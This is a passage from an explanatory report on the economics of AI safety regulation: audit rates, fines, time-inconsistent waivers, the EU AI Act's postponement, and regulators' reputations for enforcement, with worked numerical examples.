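In all of these cases, the firm has to believe that audits will happen at the stated rate. A published random draw could help, as could a record of past audits, which a later section covers.

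### What changes when the firm looks ahead

A forward-looking firm also responds to consequences that come later, so the regulator can support a higher standard with the same number of audits. Suppose that a firm caught violating this year also loses its licence next year, and with it $60 million in profit. The firm now complies if

s ≤ p × (F + δ × L)

where L is the profit it would lose next year. With a 25 percent audit rate and a $100 million fine, a firm that discounts at 15 percent a year will meet a standard of up to $38 million. At 30 percent, the limit is $36.5 million. For a myopic firm it stays at $25 million.

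The regulator's promises now have value, but it may not want to keep them. *Deterministic Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (Ni, Liu and Zhang, 2022) distinguishes a leader that announces its policy one stage at a time from one that announces everything at the start. The second leader has more influence, but its plan is generally time-inconsistent, meaning that it will later want to depart from the plan. For example, a regulator might announce a ban on failing models and later waive it.

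Looking ahead doesn't always create this conflict. Martín Herrán and Rubio's *On coincidence of feedback and global Stackelberg equilibria* identifies a class of games in which a regulator that announces its rule for the whole game gets the same result as one that chooses again at every moment.

### Safety work that has to start early

The model has treated each year's safety work as a separate task that the firm can buy when it falls due. That may be reasonable for publishing a report, but it's a poor assumption for safeguards that engineers have to design into an AI model before training, or for a security system that takes a year to build.

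Suppose a standard takes effect next year, and meeting it will cost $30 million. If the firm spends $10 million on preparation now, the cost next year falls to $5 million. The preparation saves $25 million a year from now, so a firm invests if

10 ≤ δ × 25

which means that its discount factor must be at least 0.4. A myopic firm never invests, however large the saving. It arrives at the deadline unprepared and faces the full $30 million.

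A discount factor of 0.4 over one year is a discount rate of 150 percent. Even a venture capitalist who discounts at 70 percent would pay for the preparation. Discounting at ordinary rates becomes a problem only when the work has to start much earlier.

| Firm's annual discount rate | Longest gap between preparation and saving at which it still invests |
|---|---|
| 3% | 31 years |
| 15% | 6.6 years |
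| 30% | 3.5 years |
| 70% | 1.7 years |
| Myopic firm, one-year periods | It never invests |

A high discount rate is unlikely to explain why a developer that plans several years ahead hasn't prepared for a deadline next year. The developer may doubt that the regulator will hold to the date. If it puts the chance below 40 percent, and the preparation is useless unless the regulator does hold to the date, investing doesn't pay at any positive discount rate.

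Enforcement is also harder when a firm arrives unprepared. With a $100 million fine, a 5 percent audit rate is enough to make the prepared firm finish the work, while the unprepared firm needs a 30 percent rate. At a 20 percent rate, the prepared firm would comply and the unprepared firm would not, although both had the same notice of the same rule. If the missing work takes longer than the time left, the firm cannot finish it by the deadline at any audit rate, and can only delay its product or break the rule.

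The regulator can plan ahead for the firm by making the preparation itself compulsory now. A 10 percent audit rate this year enforces the $10 million of early work, and a 5 percent rate next year enforces the rest. If an audit costs $20 million, the two years of safety work and audits cost $18 million on average, compared with $36 million for waiting until the deadline. This works on a myopic firm because the regulator checks each duty in the year it applies.

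The regulator must know early on what to require, which is harder for safety research that may not lead anywhere than for a security system that engineers know how to build. If the regulator requires the wrong preparation, the firm spends $10 million and still faces the $30 million bill.

### Safety floors for developers and specialists

Early safety work can also be done by a different company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari work out how a general-purpose developer and the specialist that adapts its model respond to minimum safety levels set for one or both of them.

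In the simplest version of the model, the general-purpose developer first brings the technology to a safety level x, at a cost of x². The specialist then raises it to a final level y, at a cost of (y − x)². The two companies share the product's revenue, which equals y because customers pay more for a safer product.

If the specialist and the developer split revenue equally, an extra unit of safety earns each company half a unit of revenue. Each adds safety until a further increase would cost more than it earns, which happens at 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

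Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, just below what the companies were already achieving, and requires nothing of the developer. If the developer cuts its contribution to zero, the specialist must supply the whole 0.49. The developer then saves its entire cost of 0.0625 and loses only 0.005 in revenue. Without the requirement, it would have lost 0.125 in revenue, because the specialist would have added only 0.25.

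The table shows this case and three others, all with an equal split.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
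| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety to the level of the floor, a drop of at most about a quarter. A lower floor changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by withdrawing. In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the companies instead bargain over the revenue split. With a floor of 0.49, the developer gets 88 percent of the revenue and contributes 0.245, the specialist makes no profit, and final safety is again 0.49.

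They prove that some weak floor on the specialist will backfire whenever costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies receive some of the revenue. They also solve 49,686 versions of a larger game in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Floors backfired there too, mostly when they were just below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway and fell mainly on the specialist.

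A strict floor on the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer takes all the profit. With floors on both companies, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. The companies could not reach this result by a simple agreement. Suppose the developer contributed 0.5 and the specialist promised to bring the product up to 1. The specialist would then make more by adding only 0.25, which would raise its profit to 0.313 and leave the developer with 0.125. The developer would foresee this and contribute less. The floors make the promise enforceable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

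Laufer cautions in Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether a government should use audits, liability or taxes. The exact numbers also depend on simple cost curves. Still, a regulator that writes a rule for one company should check how the rule changes what the other companies contribute.

### Which of these results survive myopia

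In this model, the developer chooses its contribution by predicting the specialist's response and the resulting revenue. If this all happens within one planning period, a myopic developer makes the same calculation and every result still holds. Myopia matters if the developer pays for safety in one period and receives revenue in the next.

Discounting multiplies the developer's revenue by its discount factor. It leaves the specialist's revenue unchanged, since the specialist moves last and earns its revenue immediately. The next table compares no rule with floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist, still under the equal split.

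| Developer's discount factor | Final safety with no rule | Floors on the specialist alone that backfire | Developer's profit with no rule | Developer's profit with both floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 to 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| 0.87 (15% a year) | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.47 | 0.156 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.31 to 0.375 | 0.078 | 0 |
| 0 (myopic) | 0.25 | None | 0 | −0.25 |

The backfiring effect shrinks as the developer becomes less patient and disappears when the developer is myopic. A weak floor backfires by letting the developer withdraw voluntary safety work, and a myopic developer does none. The floor of 0.49 that slightly reduced safety in the original example would nearly double it with a myopic developer, from 0.25 to 0.49. This is not an argument for myopia, since safety without a rule is only half as high as in the original example.

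The finding that both companies profit from floors is less robust, because the developer gains only if its discount factor is above about 0.76 (a discount rate of 31 percent per period). Below that, floors on both companies still raise safety, but the developer would prefer no rule. Below 0.5, it would rather not build the model, because the required safety work costs more than the discounted revenue. A regulator could make a myopic developer meet the floor only by threatening it with a loss in the current period, such as lost sales of its existing models.

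### A floor on the developer alone

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reports a more favourable result for weak rules. In his model, an AI provider and the competing businesses it supplies both invest by collecting data for safety training. Requiring a minimum investment from either the provider or the businesses never reduces total investment, although the businesses may cut back their own when the minimum applies to the provider. Tsoy attributes Laufer and colleagues' finding that weak rules can backfire to their model's simpler cost curves and less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining.

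The provider in Tsoy's model invests before it negotiates the fees that pay for the investment. If those fees came in a later period, a myopic provider would invest nothing beyond the required minimum. The businesses would make up some or all of the difference if they had enough to gain from safer models, but with their own data, which helps only their own products. The required minimum would then matter more than it does in Tsoy's model, though setting it too high could still drive the provider out of the market.

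Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with a well-designed audit and fines large enough that no company gains by violating the standard. In the audit model, this means that p × F always exceeds the cost of compliance. He also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors, such as toxic output or bad advice, that become less frequent with more training data.

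## When the regulator is tempted to relax its own standard

A forward-looking developer has reason to build safeguards early if it expects the regulator to enforce the standard later. But when the time comes, the regulator may have good reasons not to enforce it, even if its officials are honest, well informed and patient.

### Why a good plan stops being the best one

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) compared discretion, where officials do whatever is best in the current situation, with rules, where they settle in advance what they will do. They found that discretion gave worse results even when everyone agreed on the goal and officials knew the effects of their actions, because people's decisions today depend partly on what they expect officials to do tomorrow.

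One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. If the government would never pay for flood defences, people would stay away. But once the houses are there, dams and levees are worth building. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the dams. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, society gains from letting everyone copy it, but fewer people would invent things if they expected that.

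The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let x1 and x2 be firms' choices in years 1 and 2, and let π2 be the government's policy in year 2. A government choosing π2 at the start should adjust it until its effects on social welfare balance:

direct effect of π2 + effect through x2 + effect through x1 = 0

By year 2, firms have already made choice x1, so an official who reconsiders the policy leaves out the third term. The reconsidered policy matches the original only if that term is zero. The term is zero if, for example, firms ignore future policy, as the myopic firms in the previous section did, which is why time inconsistency did not arise there.

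Kydland and Prescott stress that an official with discretion, as they define it, considers the whole future. They write that officials should not have discretion, but that the reason is "not that they are stupid or evil".

### A waiver worked through

Suppose a developer can spend $30 million on safeguards while designing a model. The model is worth $200 million to society, including the developer's profit, but without safeguards its expected harm is $120 million. If the developer skips the safeguards, the regulator can either grant a waiver or block the release until the developer adds them. Blocking puts staff out of work, leaves customers without the service and gives foreign rivals a year to catch up, so the model is then worth only $60 million.

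| What happens | Developer's profit | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Developer builds safeguards | $70 million | $170 million |
| Developer skips them, regulator grants a waiver | $100 million | $80 million |
| Developer skips them, regulator blocks the release | $20 million | $60 million |

Once the developer has skipped the safeguards, a waiver is better for society than a ban. The developer foresees this and skips them, and society gets $80 million. If the regulator could commit in advance to blocking a release without safeguards, the developer would build them, so the regulator would never have to block the release and society would get $170 million.

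Safeguards are worth building if they prevent more than $30 million of expected harm, but blocking an unsafe model is better than granting a waiver only if the harm exceeds $140 million. If the harm falls between these figures, the regulator has good reason to announce the standard but will be tempted to waive it once an unsafe model has been built. Above $140 million, the threat to block the model is believable without any special commitment, provided the regulator recognises how large the harm is. The range in which the regulator is tempted widens as more jobs and services come to depend on the product. If blocking the release cost society $300 million instead of $140 million, the regulator would waive the standard for any harm below $300 million.

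The developer may not be sure what the regulator will do. If it pays for safeguards now and earns its profit a year later, it builds them if

30 ≤ δ × q × 80

where q is the probability that the regulator would block an unsafe model, and $80 million is the difference in profit between a waiver and a ban. A developer that doesn't discount needs q to be at least 37.5 percent. At a discount rate of 15 percent, q has to be 43 percent, and at 70 percent it has to be 64 percent. Impatient developers therefore need a more credible regulator. If a developer's discount factor is below 0.375, even certain enforcement won't persuade it.

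Whether the regulator enforces its standard also depends on what other developers do. If one developer skips the safeguards and its rivals don't, the regulator can block its model and customers can switch to a rival. Suppose that option raises the value to society after a ban from $60 million to $150 million. The regulator would then enforce the standard, and the developer would comply. If every developer has skipped the safeguards, a ban would shut down the whole market, so the regulator would go back to granting waivers. A developer that expects its rivals to adopt the safeguards therefore has more reason to adopt them too.

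Economists have applied the same reasoning to banks. One example in Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency* is prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks sound. A government may announce that it will let reckless banks fail, but if a large bank is about to collapse, a rescue can look better than a financial crisis.

### The leader-follower version

Engineers had found the same problem in leader-follower games a few years earlier. *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games* (Simaan and Cruz, 1973) used a two-stage game to study a leader whose actions can depend on how the game is going. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) quotes Simaan and Cruz's conclusion that the leader's plan is the best one to announce before the game starts, but not the best from any later starting time. According to this account, Kydland and Prescott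 gave an existing result a new name.

The leader's plan violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal for the rest of the game. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, points out that the follower has no reason to change its plan as long as the leader keeps to its own.

Cruz recommends that the leader instead plan backwards from the last stage, choosing only actions that it will still want to take when the time comes. In the example above, the regulator would admit from the start that it will grant waivers. It would never break its word, but society would get $80 million instead of $170 million.

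### The inspection game

A regulator can also weaken a standard without granting a waiver, by not checking whether firms comply. In the inspection game, which models this problem, the regulator decides whether to audit and the firm decides whether to violate, and neither sees the other's choice first.

The previous section's audit example was a game of this kind. Without commitment, both sides randomised, each at the rate that made the other indifferent. In millions of dollars, those rates were:

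Audit rate = cost of compliance / fine = 25/100 = 25%

Violation rate = cost of an audit / harm prevented = 20/80 = 25%

The fine does not appear in the second equation. If the legislature doubles it to $200 million, the firm at first stops violating. The regulator's auditors then find no violations, so the regulator cuts back on audits until the audit rate reaches 12.5 percent. At that rate violating is worth the risk again, and the firm goes back to violating a quarter of the time.

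Commitment changes the effect of a larger fine. Von Stengel credits the mathematician Michael Maschler with noticing in the 1960s that an inspector gains by committing to the same audit rate. The table shows how that gain depends on the fine. The regulator's yearly losses include both harm and audit costs.

| Fine | Audit rate | Violation rate without commitment | Loss without commitment | Loss with a committed audit rate |
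|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 25% | 25% | $20 million | $5 million |
| $200 million | 12.5% | 25% | $20 million | $2.5 million |
| $400 million | 6.25% | 25% | $20 million | $1.25 million |

In this game, a bigger fine helps only a regulator that can commit. One that can't would do better to make audits cheaper. If an audit cost $10 million instead of $20 million, the violation rate would fall to 12.5 percent and the yearly loss to $10 million.

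Delaying the fine has a similar effect to reducing it. Suppose the firm pays the $100 million five years after the audit and discounts at 15 percent a year. The fine is then worth about $50 million to the firm, so the regulator has to audit half the time, but the violation rate stays at 25 percent. Discounting leads to more audits but no more violations until the delay reaches about ten years, when the fine is worth less than the cost of compliance and no audit rate can deter the firm.

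The result that fines don't reduce violations is controversial, partly because it assumes that both sides calculate perfectly. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) instead simulate 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy others doing better than themselves. Crime usually died out when penalties were very high, as common sense suggests. It also died out when penalties were only slightly larger than the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over when penalties were between these levels.

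This is weak evidence about AI developers, which are few and have lawyers to advise them. The benefit of very high penalties also depends on a modelling choice. Ishikawa and Fontanari scale everyone's rate of switching strategies by the largest payoff difference in the game, so an enormous penalty makes inspectors slower to stop inspecting. A real agency's staff would have no obvious reason to react more slowly because the fine is larger.

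In the same model, if the inspectorate is very small and crime starts out rare, the inspectors soon stop inspecting because they find too little, and crime then spreads to everyone, whatever the penalty. A new AI regulator with a small staff and a mostly compliant industry could be similarly tempted to stop auditing, and its budget would be easiest to cut when audits were working.

### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

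The EU's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, including some used in education and law enforcement. These duties are separate from those for general-purpose models. When the act came into force on 1 August 2024, it gave companies two years to prepare for the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems and three years for systems built into products.

According to the Council of the European Union (2026), the Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). That was six days before the first of the original deadlines.

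| Duty | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| National authorities set up regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting where developers can test a system under official supervision. The last row therefore gives more time to governments, not companies.

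The European Commission justified its proposal by citing missing technical standards and delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance. It argued that going ahead before these were in place could greatly increase compliance costs and slow innovation. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the missing standards are meant to help companies turn legal requirements into concrete procedures. When the Council of the European Union approved the law, Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, also spoke of a more competitive Europe and greater legal certainty, according to the Council's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*.

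Critics doubted that more time would solve the problem. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the act's main faults are in its design. The standards are supposed to work across fields as different as healthcare and policing, and there are too few qualified assessors. A company that couldn't comply in 2026 because a standard didn't exist might still be waiting for it in December 2027. Raposo also thinks the original act demands too much of high-risk systems, but she warns that delay prolongs uncertainty for the companies it is meant to help.

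Belgium supported the law but regretted another part of it, a grace period for marking AI-generated content. In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Belgium acknowledged technical difficulties but said that delaying action on the dangers of deepfakes carried considerable risk.

The postponement only partly fits Kydland and Prescott's argument. As in the waiver example, legislators changed the rule when enforcing it had become expensive, and companies that had put off preparing benefited. But some companies were unprepared because public bodies and standards organisations had not finished their work. Enforcing the original date would have punished companies for delays many could not control.

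The companies that gained most from the delay were probably those with high discount rates that had not yet prepared. Putting off a $30 million compliance cost by 16 months saves a company about $1.2 million in present value if it discounts at 3 percent, $5.1 million at 15 percent and $8.9 million at 30 percent. A company that has already spent the money saves nothing. Impatient companies therefore have the strongest reason to lobby for delay, and a company that expects such lobbying to succeed has less reason to prepare early.

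### Did companies slow down?

If the model is right, some companies should have slowed their preparations well before the law changed. In the previous section's example of early safety work, preparing wasn't worthwhile if the developer thought the deadline had less than a 40 percent chance of holding. A company could reasonably have put the August 2026 deadline's chances below that after the Commission's proposal, and especially after the Council and Parliament reached a deal in May 2026.

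A company might still have kept working on compliance because its customers wanted proof of it, because other laws required much of the same work, or because stopping and restarting a compliance programme is expensive. In *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the law firm Steptoe told organisations that the extra time "should not slow" their compliance efforts. Its lawyers may have thought some clients would be tempted to slow down, but the advice doesn't show what those clients did.

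Companies' spending and hiring on compliance before and after November 2025 would be better evidence. General-purpose model developers could be a comparison group, because the postponement did not change the start date of their main duties. If compliance spending fell for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models, expectations of delay would be a likely cause. Company announcements would be less useful, since few companies would want to say that they had stopped preparing for a safety law.

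### Colorado's shorter postponement

Colorado also postponed an AI law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It was to place duties on companies that develop or use AI for important decisions such as hiring and lending, starting on 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on changes to the law's substance and instead moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

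The delay was only five months, but companies had more reason to doubt the law from the start. Polis expressed reservations when he signed it and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. A company that prepared early therefore risked spending money to meet requirements that might change and a deadline that might move. In the EU, missing standards created a similar problem, but the case for delay rested more on practical readiness.

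### Breaking a promise or learning something

A regulator may change a standard without breaking a promise if it learns that the standard is unnecessary, too weak or impossible to meet. One test of whether a change breaks a promise is whether the regulator would have written the exception into the original rule, knowing that firms would read it and respond.

In the waiver example, the regulator's estimate of the expected harm is still $120 million, and it waives the requirement only because the developer has skipped the safeguards. If it had announced an exception for unprepared developers in advance, it would have encouraged every developer to be unprepared. But suppose new tests showed that the expected harm was only $20 million. The safeguards would then cost more than they were worth, and even a regulator that kept all its promises could have promised in advance to drop the requirement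 in that case.

By this test, the AI Act could have included an exception for missing technical standards from the start. The Commission's 2025 proposal came close by linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support tools, but legislators chose fixed dates instead. A conditional start date protects companies from duties they can't yet understand, but it would give those that help write the standards a reason to delay them. A final deadline would limit that problem.

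An exception for competitiveness is harder to justify. Legislators knew in 2024 that the duties would cost money and that other countries might have looser rules. If they relaxed the standard whenever those costs became politically awkward, firms would have little reason to believe that any deadline would hold.

Learning can also go wrong when the regulator treats firms' behavior as fixed. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that repeatedly estimated how companies responded to an investment tax credit, then chose the policy that looked best on that estimate. But each new policy changed how companies responded. In one example, the first two revisions made the economy more stable, but later ones left it worse off than if the credit had never varied. In another, each revision made the economy's swings larger. A regulator that keeps adjusting its audits to last year's compliance could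 make the same mistake, because that compliance was a response to last year's audits and could change under new ones.

### Limits that change with the evidence

A regulator can commit to a rule that sets out how the rule itself will be revised. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can specify different responses to different circumstances, as long as it does so in advance.

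Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, work out what such a rule might look like for a dangerous technology. In their model, a developer decides how far to take a technology, such as how large an AI model to train, and privately learns about its dangers along the way. Given the same information, the regulator would stop sooner than the developer. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how quickly, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

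The best policy combines an up-front fee with a hard limit on development. Below the limit, the developer pays no extra tax on further work, so it chooses to stop if it gets bad news, and the regulator agrees with that choice. At the limit, the developer has to stop however confident it is.

The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", when a developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same belief, would stop. This could easily happen with rare disasters, because each year without one makes the developer a little more confident, even if the technology is dangerous. Under a policy without a hard limit, such as a steady tax on development, the regulator's worst-case losses can grow without bound.

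Koh and Sanguanmoo then let the regulator learn too. The best policy is now a limit that loosens as the regulator becomes more confident that the technology is safe and tightens as it becomes more worried. The limit should depend only on the regulator's beliefs about safety, and a developer's sunk costs or the jobs it would cut do not change those beliefs.

Suppose, in a simple version, that the regulator tests a model it initially believes is 80 percent likely to be safe. Safe models pass the test 80 percent of the time and dangerous ones 10 percent. A pass raises the regulator's belief that the model is safe to 97 percent (0.64 divided by 0.66), and a failure lowers it to 47 percent (0.16 divided by 0.34). The regulator announces in advance that it will allow a release only if its belief is at least 90 percent.

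This rule preserves the developer's reason to prepare. If passing brings an extra $80 million in profit and safeguards raise the chance of passing from 10 to 80 percent, the safeguards are worth $56 million to the developer, well above their $30 million cost. With a one-year wait and a 15 percent discount rate, they are still worth $49 million. They would be worth nothing if the regulator waived the requirement for any developer that failed.

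Koh and Sanguanmoo's result does not show how the regulator would bind itself to this policy. Outsiders can't observe an official's beliefs, so a regulator that wants to grant a waiver can say that it has become more optimistic. Publishing the test results and the threshold beforehand would make that harder. But developers may know more than the regulator about which tests their models will pass, and could push for easy ones.

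A regulator can also be tempted to make its rules stricter. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator that has already collected the fee would prefer to stop development earlier than it promised, because it cares less than the developer about the profit from continuing. Kydland and Prescott describe a similar problem in the 1970s energy crisis. Taxing oil companies' "excessive" profits would not affect wells they had already drilled, but companies that expected such taxes would drill fewer new ones. A developer might likewise delay building an expensive safety system if it expected the regulator to demand a different one as soon as it was finished.

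### The case for some flexibility

A rule that is hard to change can keep a bad standard in place. AI tests can quickly become outdated, and legislators may not foresee which dangers will matter most. Kydland and Prescott allow for emergencies but otherwise prefer simple rules that make any departure obvious. They suggest that Congress could pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years.

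A two-year delay of this kind would remove much of the temptation to grant waivers, because a change made today couldn't help a product that is ready today. But in the EU, an amendment adopted in July 2026 would not have taken effect until July 2028, so the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied for almost two years even if the standards were still missing.

The waiver example can show how much an exception is worth. Suppose that a developer builds the safeguards on time, but there is a 20 percent chance that they don't work for reasons outside its control. If the regulator blocks the model anyway, society gets $30 million, the $60 million value of a late release minus the $30 million already spent. If it lets the model through, society gets $50 million. Averaged over good and bad luck, the results are:

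| Policy | Expected value to society |
|---|---|
| Full discretion, so the developer skips the safeguards | $80 million |
| Strict rule with no exceptions | $142 million |
| Strict rule with an exception for proven effort | $146 million |

In this example, the strict rule alone is much better than full discretion, and the exception improves it only slightly. The exception would help more if bad luck were common or a ban caused larger losses. It would do harm if developers could easily fake the effort, because they would skip the safeguards and claim the exception.

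Regulators themselves may resist binding commitments. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the high-risk duties fit with existing product laws. In a statement recorded with the draft law, the Commission objected that this deadline falls a full year before the duties for those products begin, and that setting it so early could make the guidance less reliable. The Commission may be right, but later guidance would give companies another reason to ask for more time.

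## How a record of enforcement keeps a standard credible

A regulator that can't bind itself by law can still build a record of enforcement. If it has refused every waiver for several years, developers may expect it to refuse the next one, and that expectation can have much of the same effect as a legal commitment. The regulator's reputation, in this sense, is how likely firms think it is to be the kind that always enforces.

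### The chain-store paradox

A record of enforcement may give firms no reason to expect more of it. Suppose a regulator has a ten-year mandate, and everyone knows that it would rather grant a waiver than block a finished model. In year 10 it has no later years to consider, so it grants the waiver. A refusal in year 9 can't change what firms expect in year 10, so it grants a waiver in year 9 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to year 1.

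Economists call this the chain-store paradox, after a chain of shops that threatens to fight each new competitor. In *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) asks what the 101st competitor should do after the chain has fought the first 100. The theory predicts that the chain will give in, but it predicted the same for each of the first 100 competitors and was wrong every time.

The paradox disappears if firms see even a small chance that the regulator is strict, meaning that it enforces the standard whatever the consequences. An ordinary regulator, which would prefer to grant waivers, may then gain by acting like a strict one.

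### How long firms can go on doubting

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, work out what a record of enforcement is worth. In their model, one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once but see everything that happened before. Here the long-lived player is the regulator, and the opponents are firms that care only about the current year. If one such firm played every year, it would behave the same way.

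Let m be the regulator's reputation at the start, and let q be the lowest probability of enforcement at which a firm complies. If safeguards cost a firm $30 million and enforcement would cost it $50 million in the same year, q is 30/50, or 0.6.

Let R be the regulator's reputation at the start of a given year, and P the probability firms give to enforcement that year. P is larger than R if an ordinary regulator might enforce too. A strict regulator enforces for certain, so by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, an act of enforcement changes the reputation to

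new R = R / P

In a year when firms doubt the regulator enough to violate, P is below q, so enforcement multiplies the reputation by more than 1/q. After K such years, the reputation is above m/q^K. A probability can't exceed 1, so

K ≤ ln m / ln q

With m = 0.05 and q = 0.6, the right-hand side is 2.996/0.511, or 5.86. If a regulator always enforces, there can therefore be at most five years in which firms doubt it. Even at the slowest possible pace, its reputation rises from 5 percent to 8, 14, 23, 39 and then 64 percent, at which point firms comply.

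The reputation rises this slowly only if firms think an ordinary regulator would often enforce too. If they expected every ordinary regulator to give in, a single refusal to do so would prove that this one was strict. Enforcement therefore strengthens a regulator's reputation most when firms don't expect it.

### What those years cost the regulator

In the earlier waiver example, society gets $170 million if the developer builds safeguards, $80 million if the regulator grants a waiver and $60 million if it blocks an unsafe model. Suppose this choice comes up every year, and developers expect a ban to cost them only $50 million because they hope to recover some of the loss on appeal. They then comply when q is 0.6.

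A regulator that always enforces gets $60 million in each of up to five doubtful years and $170 million in every other year. The worst case is that the doubtful years all come first. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the resulting minimum, where δ is the regulator's discount factor:

Average yearly value = δ^5 × 170 + (1 − δ^5) × 60

| | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
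| Weight on the first five years | 41% | 97% |
| Present value of the loss from banning instead of waiving for five years | $82 million | $39 million |
| Present value of the gain from compliance afterwards | $531 million | $6 million |
| Average yearly value of always enforcing, at worst | $125 million | $63 million |
| Average yearly value of always waiving | $80 million | $80 million |

A regulator gains from building a reputation for enforcement, even in the worst case, if its discount factor is above about 0.71 (a discount rate below about 41 percent a year). A less patient regulator would rather grant waivers.

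In this calculation, the regulator has to be patient, but the firms give the future no weight. The firms comply because they expect enforcement this year, and they expect it because the regulator enforced the standard in earlier years.

The next table changes the starting reputation and the probability that firms require, with the same values to society.

| Starting reputation (m) | Probability firms require (q) | Most years of doubt | Worst-case average at 0.9 | Worst-case average at 0.5 |
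|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 2 | $149 million | $88 million |
| 5% | 0.6 | 5 | $125 million | $63 million |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 13 | $88 million | $60 million |
| 5% | 0.9 | 28 | $66 million | $60 million |

Cutting a regulator's starting reputation by a factor of 50 raises the limit only from five years to 13, and a patient regulator still gains from enforcing. The required probability of enforcement, q, matters more. If compliance costs almost as much as the penalty, firms comply only when they are nearly certain of enforcement, and convincing them could take decades. A larger penalty lowers q, which shortens the time a regulator needs to convince them.

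Forward-looking firms can be harder to convince because they might fear that the regulator will demand more as soon as they comply. Years of penalties for firms that didn't comply can't disprove this, since nobody has yet seen how the regulator treats a firm that does. Wolitzky explains that the guarantee can therefore fail even when the regulator is far more patient than the firm, although several extra assumptions restore it.

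### Elections, turnover and the regulator's patience

A discount factor of 0.5 would be far too low for a government's investment plans, but it may suit an official who expects to leave soon. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, adjust for possible replacement in the same way as the earlier example of a manager who might leave. If an official discounts at 3 percent a year, has a one-in-three chance of leaving each year and cares only about results while in office, the combined discount factor is 0.65. Always enforcing is then worth $72 million a year at worst, less than the $80 million from waivers. The chance of leaving would have to be below about 27 percent for the worst case under enforcement to be worth more than waivers.

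A fixed term, by contrast, may weaken a regulator's credibility only near the end. In the chain-store game with a small chance that the incumbent is strict, competitors stay out until the last few periods, and the number of those periods doesn't depend on how long the game lasts. By analogy, a regulator with an eight-year term would be credible for more years than one with a four-year term, and the weak period at the end would be no longer.

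A change of government can also make firms reassess a regulator from scratch. If its reputation fell back to 5 percent every four years, a regulator that needed up to five years to convince firms might never do so. Permanent staff and a separate budget help an agency because firms can treat its record as evidence of how the next director will act. Elections don't always weaken enforcement, since voters may reward an official who sues an unpopular company. But they favour cases that make news before the vote over audits that might deter violations years later.

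### Why a good reputation can fade

So far, firms have seen every enforcement decision. Suppose instead that they see only whether any audit becomes public during the year. A strict regulator always audits thoroughly, and an audit becomes public in 80 percent of years. Firms assume that an ordinary regulator cuts back, which lowers the figure to 50 percent.

If the regulator's reputation is 50 percent, a year with a public audit raises it to 62 percent, and a year without one lowers it to 29 percent. If its reputation is 99 percent, an audit raises it to 99.4 percent, and a year without one lowers it only to 97.5 percent. A regulator that firms already trust therefore loses very little reputation by cutting back on audits for a year. Because audits are expensive, it sometimes does cut back, and over many years firms learn this from the missing audits.

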